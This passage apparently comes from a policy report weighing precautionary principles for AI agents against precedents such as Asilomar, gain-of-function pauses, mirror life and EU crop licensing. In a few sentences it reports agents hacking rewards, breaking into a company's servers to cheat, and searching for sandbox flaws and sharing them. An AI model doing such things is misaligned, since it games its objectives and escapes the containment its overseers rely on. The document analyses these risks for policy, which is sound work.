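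Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, dealt more directly with the charge that the principle forbids everything. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he treated the principle as a template with three parts to fill in: how severe the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution should follow. A measure is proportionate if it is consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also count against it, and efficient if no other consistent measure is less costly.

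A version of the precautionary principle could require a ban on anything that might cause a catastrophe. Agents might cause one, so this version supports banning them. But enforcing the ban might start a war between nuclear powers, so the same version also counts against the ban. Its supporters have to fix this inconsistency, and they could do so by requiring more evidence, such as a known mechanism together with signs of it in real systems. The danger from agents arguably meets that standard, since researchers can explain how training rewards cheating and have watched agents break into a company's servers to cheat. If the war scenario doesn't meet it, the revised version supports restrictions on agents without also forbidding those restrictions. The efficiency requirement then favours less burdensome restrictions that work, such as training agents without internet access, over a ban.

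Steel's test requires people to apply the same standard to the dangers of AI and the dangers of restricting it, which supporters and opponents of restrictions often fail to do. The test doesn't establish how strong the evidence for each danger is. A diplomat who applies it may still find it more convincing that a ban could lead to war than that reward hacking could lead to extinction.

### Ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four colleagues argued in 2014 that some losses shouldn't be weighed against benefits in the usual way. A gambler who loses £10 can play again and may win it back. If he loses everything, he can't make any later bets, however good they would have been, so the average return over many bets doesn't apply to him.

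Even a small risk of ruin becomes large with repetition. In the worked example, a risk of 0.40 per cent made agents as good a choice as riskless narrow systems. Suppose each new generation of agents carries that risk, independently of the others. After 50 generations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18 per cent. Companies release new models several times a year, so a level of risk that looks acceptable for one release could be a terrible policy.

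An expected-value calculation can account for part of this argument. Extinction would also destroy the benefits of all later releases, so if people expect many later releases, the loss should be set much higher than 10,000. Taleb and his colleagues went further and argued that no benefit could justify a risk of ruin for everyone.

They answered the objection that the principle leads to paralysis by reserving it for harm that could spread everywhere and never be undone. Their main example was genetically modified crops. They thought nuclear power stations mostly call for ordinary risk management, because even a terrible accident does limited damage. The same is clearly true of a Waymo taxi, since a crash harms only what is nearby. Copies of a generalist agent can run in thousands of places at once and affect any computer they can reach, so a failure could spread, though it is still disputed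 whether it could ruin everyone.

Sunstein's objection also applies in part to their rule, because humanity already faces some risk of ruin from pandemics and nuclear war. If advanced AI could reduce those risks, then refusing to build it carries a risk of ruin too. People would have to compare the two risks, which again requires at least a rough idea of their size.

### The case against delay

The philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004. More is associated with transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. The principle starts from the freedom to innovate, which More considered vital to humanity. Under this principle, people deciding on a restriction should count the opportunities it would destroy as fully as the harm it would prevent, and those who want the restriction bear the burden of proof. This roughly reverses the Wingspread statement,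 which puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

More accepted some restrictions but, much like the European Commission, wanted them to be in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. He also gave priority to more certain threats over less certain ones, and to irreversible effects over temporary ones. A catastrophe from AI would be uncertain and irreversible, so the first of these rules would give it low priority and the second would give it high priority.

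In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies the case against delay. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers to compare it with a risky operation for severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it she will die soon anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

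He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

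which is true whenever *x* is below 97.1 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 per cent.

These limits are far higher than the 0.40 per cent in the worked example, mostly because the loss is much smaller relative to the gain. In the example, the loss from a catastrophe is a hundred times the gain from agents. For Bostrom, each person loses 40 years in a catastrophe and gains another 1,360 if AI succeeds, so the loss is about a thirty-fourth of the gain. He gets this ratio by counting only people who are already alive, which he calls the person-affecting perspective. He leaves the perspective that includes future generations for later work. If the people who would otherwise have been born count too, the loss from extinction is far greater.

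A more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting allows researchers to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress in safety. The figures in brackets are for people who value each year 3 per cent less than the year before it:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
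|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11 years) | 14 years (16 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

The yearly reductions are relative, so a 10 per cent reduction takes a risk of 20 per cent down to 18, a gain of two percentage points. During the same year, one person in forty dies, and four-fifths of those people would have survived the launch, so the loss is also two points. Because the gain and the loss nearly cancel out, the best delay is only a few months. By the same formula, if the risk starts higher, the launch should wait until it falls to about 19 per cent, a risk of everyone dying that few governments would openly accept.

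In Bostrom's model, the best launch date depends heavily on people's preferences. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and slow progress, people who value all years equally should launch at once, while those who discount future years by 3 per cent should wait 29 years. The old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young do. Bostrom also models people who value extra years less the more of them they have, noting that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. This preference makes them more cautious, but not dramatically so at the strength he considers typical.

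He concludes that the best course is to move quickly toward very capable AI and pause just before deploying it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and expect safety to improve quickly for a while. In one version, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and then more slowly. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20 per cent and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent.

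Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He objects even though he has something to gain from longer life, since he is 58 and counts his own chance of reaching 65 among the things at stake. A commenter on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that people would use a calculation that leaves out most of the moral and practical problems as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom does warn that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

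An earlier model, Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), used the interests of humanity as a whole and produced a much lower figure. It compared the danger of launching AGI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. He added that people who cared only about their own survival should gamble more, which is worrying if such people run the companies.

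Bostrom's calculation compares superintelligence with ordinary mortality, not with what narrow systems could achieve. To make that comparison, one can replace the 40 years in his formula with the life expectancy that narrow systems would provide. If that were 60 years, the acceptable risk would still be about 96 per cent. If it were 700, the limit would be 50 per cent. As in the worked example, the case for taking the risk gets weaker as the safer alternative gets better.

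Bostrom grants that a medical breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, and that specialised AI might produce it. If people knew that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, when the risk would be very small. Supporters of narrow systems could use this argument, but they would first have to show that such systems can bring about a breakthrough of this kind. AlphaFold's successes in predicting protein structures are still a long way from that.

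Bostrom's paper lists several ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes. Computing power could build up during the pause and make progress more abrupt afterwards. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept a later one, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerous concentration of power. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, the competitor may catch up before the precautions are ready.

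### A version that can guide the choice

The European Commission's version of the precautionary principle is more useful for choosing between AI systems than Rio's or Wingspread's. Officials who apply the Commission's version have to compare action with inaction, look for a safer substitute, and try lesser restrictions before a ban. Rio's version is too weak because it only removes an excuse for delay, and Wingspread's is too strong because every option involves some threat of harm.

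The guidelines' version of the precautionary principle needs two changes to deal with catastrophic risk. The guidelines tell officials to compare the "most likely" consequences of acting and not acting, which leaves out unlikely catastrophes. Officials should also weigh the worst realistic outcomes on both sides, using the same standard of evidence, as Steel recommends. And they should demand proof of safety in advance only where a failure could spread widely and be irreversible, the limit Taleb and his colleagues proposed. Without that limit, officials would have to demand proof for every laboratory robot.

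Under this version, the chemist could use her structure predictor and her robot with ordinary safety rules and separate controls on dangerous molecules. Before selling her a generalist agent, the seller would have to produce evidence that people could contain and stop it. The seller should provide this evidence because it has the records, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

If the evidence was poor, officials would look for the least restrictive measure that worked. They might keep the agent off the internet, limit its spending or require approval for certain actions. They would consider a ban if those measures failed, which is a real possibility given how easily OpenAI's agents kept finding ways out of their sandboxes. Scientist AI would be an obvious safer substitute, but nobody has built it yet. The European Commission counts funding research as a precaution, so governments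 could fund Scientist AI's development now, before deciding whether to ban anything.

No version of the principle specifies how much risk to accept. The European Commission calls that decision "eminently political", and the gap between 0.40 and 97 per cent shows how much the decision depends on whose lives count and what people expect to gain.

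## Recombinant DNA: a short moratorium and graded containment

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Nobody knew how likely the new bacteria were to be dangerous. The biologists stopped some of these experiments for seven months, then resumed most of them with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. People who want limits on AI often cite this as a precedent. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, held an AI conference at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the biologists had met.

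### The letter of 1974

The controversy began with a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz was interested in growing the virus's DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object. After consulting colleagues, Berg postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

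Joining DNA soon became much easier. Researchers found an enzyme that cut DNA in a way that left "sticky" ends, which would attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described using it to combine two plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The participants wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences asking for a study of the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

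*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories included Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who were giving up experiments they might have done themselves. The group acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile research might never happen as a result.

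Many scientists objected to the moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it. Both helped organise the conference that followed, so they aren't neutral judges of its success. But the request was fairly easy to accept, because it covered only some experiments and the signatories proposed an international meeting early the next year to reconsider it.

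### What the conference decided

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to study a possible danger without exposing anyone to it. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky later asked how anyone could have found out the truth "without taking a minimum of risk".

Containment offered a solution. Scientists could keep organisms inside the laboratory and also use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The British biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on this second method, called biological containment, and some participants worked late that night to design a safer virus for carrying genes.

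On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with appropriate safeguards. Four or five people opposed the organisers' full statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter. Cohen objected to approving a text before he had seen its final wording. The published version is *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Its two main principles are that scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment, and that the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The precautions should be strictest at the beginning and change as people learn more.

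Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product.

### One gene, step by step

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes them and estimates their cost:

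| Level | Main requirements | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice on an open bench | None |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments, and a safety cabinet for work that produces a lot of airborne droplets | Little, as most laboratories had the equipment |
| P3 | A separate area with air flowing inwards, and cabinets for all work with open vessels | $5,000 for each cabinet, and about $200 per square foot for ventilation |
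| P4 | A sealed facility with airlocks, showers, gas-tight cabinets and treated air and waste | About $750,000 for two small rooms |

Biological containment had three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 used K-12, an ordinary laboratory strain that doesn't normally settle in the gut. For EK2, scientists weakened the bacteria or the DNA carriers, for instance by making the bacteria need unusual nutrients, so that no more than one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

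*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) illustrates the scheme with an example using bird DNA. A biologist who wanted to study the chicken gene for the main protein in egg white could cut up all the chicken's DNA and put the fragments into bacteria, a method called a shotgun experiment. Since a fragment might contain an unknown virus or a harmful gene, she had to use a P3 laboratory and EK2 bacteria.

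If she first purified the gene to 99 per cent and had evidence that it was harmless, she could relax one of the two precautions by one level, to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If she did the shotgun experiment instead, she could pick out the bacteria that had received the gene and study them thoroughly. If she found enough evidence that they contained nothing harmful, she could continue at P2 with EK1, which required little more than an ordinary laboratory. The guidelines therefore gave her a reason to investigate the risk.

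A colleague who wanted to do the same with human DNA needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so he needed a P4 facility, and fewer than 30 facilities in the United States could potentially qualify. Another colleague who wanted to copy the botulinum toxin gene couldn't do it at all.

NIH also tried to estimate the chance of harm from a hypothetical low-risk experiment. It put the chance of a bacterium escaping at one in 100, of surviving outside at one in 10,000, and of establishing itself at one in a million. Together, these give a one in a trillion chance of harm per bacterium, even if every later step toward harm were certain. But NIH pointed out that this has to be compared with the number of bacteria in the experiment. A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion, so these figures imply roughly one harmful event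 per litre. The figures were only illustrative, and NIH said that for many experiments nobody could yet assign probabilities.

The guidelines were considerably stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, and scientists who broke them could lose their NIH funding. NIH expected voluntary compliance to weaken over time without such a penalty. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), other federal agencies later agreed to impose the same rules on the research they funded. The guidelines still weren't law, and private companies followed them voluntarily.

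### What the precaution cost

The moratorium lasted seven months, but Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, says that the Asilomar restrictions didn't loosen substantially until the end of 1978. Strict precaution therefore lasted nearly four and a half years. By then, scientists had much better evidence that K-12 was unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded that this was not a serious hazard.

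Some research had to wait for special laboratories or weakened bacteria. The delay may also have harmed patients. In 1976, NIH hoped that bacteria would one day make human insulin and human growth hormone. The growth hormone then came only from corpses. American regulators approved the bacterial insulin in 1982 and the bacterial growth hormone in 1985, the same year that doctors linked growth hormone from corpses to a fatal brain disease.

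No one knows how much sooner these products would have come without the guidelines. Berg and Singer say the products took longer than expected because manipulating genes was harder than scientists had thought. They credit the precautions with helping to prevent restrictive national laws, which might have lasted longer. By 1995, most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special permission, and good high schools included them in their courses.

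### What the absence of disaster shows

Berg and Singer report that scientists did millions of recombinant DNA experiments over twenty years without any documented harm to public health. The experiments may have been harmless all along, or the containment may have worked. Results from the 1970s alone can't show which explanation is right, because the riskiest experiments were either restricted to the safest laboratories or forbidden.

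The later safety record is useful evidence because it stayed good after most of the restrictions were lifted. If a million independent experiments cause no harm, a standard statistical rule puts the average risk per experiment probably below about three in a million. That is strong evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA work is safe, but a rare type of experiment could still be very dangerous even if the average risk is low. The record also isn't evidence about experiments that scientists still do only under strict containment.

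Even if the experiments were certainly safe, that wouldn't prove that the moratorium was a mistake. Suppose that the evidence available in 1974 justified a 5 per cent chance that one of the postponed experiments would start an epidemic. Nineteen times out of twenty, the experiments would turn out to be harmless. Waiting seven months could still have been right, just as it can be right to insure a house that never burns down.

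For the same reason, the good outcome doesn't prove the moratorium was wise. The policy would look just as successful if Watson, who soon regretted it, had been right that the danger was imaginary.

### Who decided, and what they left out

Berg chose the final list of scientists invited to Asilomar. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended, and a few lawyers spoke. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter saying that their profession couldn't regulate this work wisely by itself. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

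The scientists had an interest in continuing their research. Some also lacked relevant knowledge, because molecular biologists often had little training in infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked members of the panel that had proposed the rules for bacteria to raise their hands if they had handled microbes that could cause epidemics. They had to admit they had too little experience. So the scientists were only partly judging their own field.

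A defender could reply that the scientists who noticed the danger raised it before any outsider did, even though they were the ones who might lose from restrictions. They also didn't make the final decision alone. Before issuing the guidelines, NIH held a public meeting in February 1976 with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. But of the 14 members Singer lists on the committee that drafted the guidelines, only one, a professor of public affairs, came from outside the natural sciences and medicine.

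The conference also left out deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering people's genes. Berg and Singer say the organisers omitted ethics on purpose, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses were still far off. That seems reasonable for a meeting that lasted less than four days and barely reached agreement on laboratory safety.

The omission of misuse is harder to defend. NIH gave misuse one paragraph in the 1976 draft, mostly to report a government lawyer's view that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty against germ weapons, covered recombinant DNA. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the treaty took effect a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Graded containment could not prevent this, because it only helps people who want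 to keep a microbe from escaping.

### Gain-of-function research

Some of the experiments that Asilomar put off became possible as laboratories improved. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial kind makes a dangerous virus more deadly or more contagious, usually to learn how it might evolve naturally. In 2011, two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

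In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the government began special reviews of proposed experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus.

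The government announced a broader review policy in 2024, due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a replacement policy was ready. He gave officials 120 days to write one, but they missed the deadline.

This funding pause, like the 1974 moratorium, was followed by rules based on risk, but the danger is harder to test safely. Biologists could test whether K-12 was dangerous by using weakened or harmless versions, while a scientist who wants to know whether a flu virus can become more contagious may have to make one that is. Years without an accident are also less reassuring when a single escape could kill millions. Supporters and critics disagree about the benefits too, since surveillance or safer experiments might provide much of the same information. And a funding pause leaves privately funded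 and foreign laboratories free to continue.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

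In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a complete mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect this one. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. If it found enough food, it could spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away and asked that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, had herself worked toward creating a mirror cell.

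The scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria rejected the Asilomar solution of using weakened organisms, because an accident or a deliberate change could undo the weakness. They could ask for stricter limits than Berg had because researchers would give up less. Chemists can make mirror drugs without a mirror bacterium, and no company depends on building one.

Deciding where to stop is difficult. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, would make mirror drugs cheaper to produce but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. At meetings in 2025, scientists still disagreed about whether to permit such intermediate steps. The 2024 appeal is voluntary, and nobody has announced a mirror bacterium.

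### How far the comparison with AI goes

Asilomar worked partly because the people involved knew one another and many depended on the same funder. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so an agreement should be possible in principle. But these companies fund their own work, so no agency can stop them by withdrawing a grant, and thousands of other businesses can turn the companies' models into agents.

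The high cost of entry should make frontier AI training easier to restrict than recombinant DNA research was. NIH called recombinant DNA a simple and inexpensive way to produce genes, yet it still persuaded scientists to follow the guidelines. Training a frontier model requires huge data centres, which are much easier to find than a biology laboratory. This advantage disappears once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, because running a copy is far cheaper than training the model.

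Commercial pressure was much weaker in 1975. The Asilomar statement noted that the new methods had no practical application yet. Stanford did apply for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, but nobody had customers to lose yet. AI companies already sell agents, which may be why their pauses in 2026 mostly affected training and left existing products on sale.

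The comparison is weakest on containment. A biologist can still run her experiment with a bacterium weakened so that it can't live in the gut, but an agent without internet access loses much of what its owner wants it for. Unlike bacteria, agents can also look for ways to escape. OpenAI's agents searched for flaws in their sandboxes and told one another what they found.

Developers could still use graded containment for testing, starting a new agent in strict isolation and granting it more access as evidence came in, much as the biologist moved her chicken gene to a simpler laboratory. But her evidence remained valid, because the gene would make the same protein the following year. A developer would have to start again with each new model, and might have to repeat some tests whenever a customer gave the agent new tools.

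## Genetically modified crops in Europe: precaution written into law

The United States loosened its guidelines on recombinant DNA within a few years, as evidence came in that ordinary experiments were safe. The European Union (EU) adopted a more lasting precaution when companies wanted to plant modified crops in open fields. Nobody may grow or sell a genetically modified crop in the EU until the authorities have approved that crop, even if no one has a specific reason to suspect it is harmful.

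Two laws contain the main rules. Directive 2001/18/EC covers the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment, and Regulation 1829/2003 covers food and animal feed made from them. An organism counts as a GMO if someone has altered its genes in a way that mating or natural recombination would not. The directive exempts some older methods because of their long safety record. For example, breeders need no GMO licence for a method they have used for decades, in which they expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations throughout the plant's DNA and then keep the promising plants.

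### One maize in the system

In 2001, the American seed company Pioneer applied for permission for European farmers to grow 1507 maize. The plant tolerates a weedkiller and carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through maize stems.

Under the directive, a company applies in one country, whose officials assess the crop and send their report to the others. Pioneer applied in Spain. Other governments objected to its application, so the European Commission consulted the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food. Under Regulation 1829/2003, by contrast, EFSA is responsible for the assessment from the start. Assessors look at the inserted DNA, compare the crop with a similar unmodified one, and check whether it could be toxic or cause allergies. For a crop that farmers will grow, they also consider whether its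 genes could spread and whether it could harm insects other than the pest it targets.

EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In later opinions it found that the pollen could harm some very sensitive butterflies and moths near the fields, and recommended precautions such as borders of ordinary maize.

The Commission then proposes a decision and the member states vote. A qualified majority now requires 55 per cent of the countries, representing 65 per cent of the population. If there is no such majority for or against the proposal, an appeal committee votes. If that committee is also deadlocked, the Commission can decide alone.

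The vote on 1507 in 2009 produced no majority, and the Commission took no further action. Pioneer sued, and in 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. At a meeting in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the crop, five supported it and four abstained, but under the weighted voting of the time the 19 could not reject it. Votes in 2017 were also inconclusive, and 16 years after the application the Commission had still not approved the crop.

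Yet the Commission had approved 1507 for import as animal feed in 2005 and as food in 2006, so European farmers could feed their cattle maize that they weren't allowed to plant. The distinction has some logic, because milled grain doesn't shed pollen, but EFSA had judged the risks of growing the maize manageable too.

Approval would have lasted for up to ten years and required a monitoring plan. For example, the owner of MON810, another maize that kills corn borers, reports to the Commission every year, and farmers with more than five hectares have to use an ordinary variety for a fifth of their maize. Insects that the toxin would kill survive on the ordinary plants and mate with any resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance.

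Since 2015, a country can also prevent an approved crop from being grown on its territory. It can ask the company to leave that territory out of the application, or impose a ban for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, without disputing EFSA's view of the risks. Seventeen countries, and four regions in two others, opted out in 2015. The votes on 1507 in 2017 suggest that the change didn't end the deadlock, even though opponents no longer had to block a crop for everyone to avoid growing it themselves.

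### What Europe got from the rules

MON810, approved in 1998, is still the only modified crop that European farmers grow commercially. In 2010 the Commission approved Amflora, a potato that makes starch for industry, more than 13 years after its developer, BASF, first applied. BASF gave up selling it in Europe in 2012, and in 2013 the General Court annulled the approval because the Commission had not followed the required procedure.

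In 2017, farmers in Spain and Portugal planted about 131,500 hectares of MON810, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology. That was less than 0.1 per cent of the 190 million hectares of modified crops worldwide, and the European area has shrunk since.

The EU has treated imports differently, and by April 2015 it had approved 58 modified crops for food and feed. Its livestock farmers needed about 36 million tonnes of soya a year, but Europe grew only 1.4 million. Most of the rest came from countries where about 90 per cent of the soya was modified. *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) found that European approvals took an average of 1,763 days, or almost five years.

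The same precautionary law therefore stopped nearly all planting of genetically modified crops while allowing enormous quantities to be imported. This may be because refusing cultivation did little visible harm, whereas refusing imports would have left farmers without feed. If so, economic pressure affects a licensing system's results at least as much as the standard of proof does, and companies that already depend on AI agents would put heavy pressure on their regulators.

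### The World Trade Organization and the limits of delay

In June 1999, five European governments announced that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization that the EU had stopped approving these crops altogether. The EU denied that there was a moratorium.

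The panel that heard the case ruled in 2006 that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay" in breach of trade law. It also found undue delay in 24 of 27 individual applications and ruled against bans that six European countries had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. Trade law allows provisional bans when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the EU's own scientists had been able to assess these crops.

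The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, whether they were essentially like conventional ones, or whether the EU could require approval before sale. It also declined to say whether the precautionary principle had become a general principle of international law.

It rejected caution as a reason for giving no answer. A regulator who lacks evidence can refuse an application, or grant it with conditions, and reconsider later. The applicant then has a decision to challenge, and the regulator has to give reasons. This limit didn't stop Europe from delaying, as the later history of 1507 shows, but it is sensible for any precautionary regime. In its 2000 guidelines, the Commission wanted research to continue while a precaution was in force, and leaving an application undecided gives people little reason to do that research.

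### Could a crop ruin everything?

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Nassim Taleb and his colleagues argued that no benefit justifies a risk of ruin for everyone, and they used modified crops as their main example. Pollen and seeds carry genes beyond the field, so nobody can recall a mistake. Companies also sell a few varieties across whole continents, so a hidden fault would appear in many places at once. A traditional breeder's mistakes stay local at first, and generations of farmers discard the bad plants before a variety spreads. Tests can't replace that slow selection, they argued, because ecosystems are too complex to predict. They compared taking reassurance from the absence of disaster so far to taking it from having survived a few rounds of Russian roulette.

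The most thorough reply is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its committee examined about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. It compared long-term trends in illness in North America, where people had eaten the crops since the 1990s, and western Europe, where people had eaten few of them, and found no difference it could attribute to the crops. The committee did find that insects and weeds had evolved resistance in some places where farmers relied too heavily on one toxin or weedkiller, which is a serious but gradual farming problem.

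Most of the crops on those 190 million hectares have the same two kinds of trait, tolerance to weedkillers and resistance to insects, so the hectares are not millions of independent trials. The evidence is very good for those traits and much weaker for any new ones companies add.

The comparison with ordinary breeding weakens Taleb's argument more. Conventional breeding also makes large, unplanned genetic changes, and it has sometimes produced harmful food. American growers had to give up the Lenape potato in 1970, three years after its release, because it contained too much of a natural toxin. In the same year, a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop. Most of the country's maize shared a trait that had arisen without genetic engineering. Seed companies used the trait to save labour, but it also made the plants vulnerable to the fungus.

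The 1970 maize blight supports Taleb's worry about uniformity and speed, but it undermines his case for targeting genetically modified crops, because a ban on them would not have made the epidemic less likely. If the danger comes from growing genetically similar plants everywhere, a limit on how much land one variety may occupy would address it, however that variety was bred.

### Golden Rice and the cost of waiting

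Critics of precaution most often cite Golden Rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, scientists working in Switzerland and Germany, announced it in 2000. Its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries, where many families eat little besides rice.

*Potential impact and cost-effectiveness of Golden Rice* (Stein, Sachdev and Qaim, 2006) estimated that India lost about 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to vitamin A deficiency. Golden Rice would save about 1.4 million of those years under optimistic assumptions and 0.2 million under pessimistic ones. The assumptions differed on how much beta-carotene the rice would contain, how much would survive storage and cooking, how well the body would convert it to vitamin A, and how many people would eat the rice.

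In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) used such figures to estimate that delaying Golden Rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India over the previous decade. Their estimate assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from the early 2000s if governments had let them.

That assumption is doubtful. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that researchers had to develop another, announced in 2005, with up to 23 times as much. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that Asian farmers plant. One line yielded poorly in Philippine trials, and its developers switched to another. In India, scientists found that an inserted gene had disrupted one of the rice's own genes, leaving short plants with pale leaves. Stone and Glover (2017), in *Disembedding grain*, concluded that activists were not the main cause of the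 delay, because the crop still wasn't ready. Supporters reply that the rules on field trials made such faults slower to find. Both could be true, in which case nobody can say how many of the 1.4 million years to attribute to precaution.

Europe's share is even harder to estimate. No European law stopped India or the Philippines from growing the rice. Critics argue that Europe influenced them indirectly, through a treaty that lets countries refuse imports of modified organisms as a precaution, and through exporters' fear of losing European customers.

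The Philippines approved the cultivation of golden rice in 2021. In April 2024, a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit, citing the lack of scientific agreement on safety. Any harm from this second delay is much easier to attribute than harm from the delay before approval, because farmers were already harvesting the crop. Decision makers rarely have to answer for such harm, because nobody can identify a child whom the missing rice would have saved, while newspapers would report on a child made ill by a modified crop.

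### Which plants leave the old rules

Gene editing was hard to fit into the European definition of a GMO. Methods such as CRISPR let a breeder change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving any DNA from another species. In 2018, the European Court of Justice ruled that plants made with these newer methods were GMOs under the directive. A breeder who edited one letter of DNA then needed a full licence, while one who used radiation to change thousands at random did not. Inspectors also couldn't enforce the distinction reliably, because a laboratory can't tell an edited plant from a natural mutant with the same DNA.

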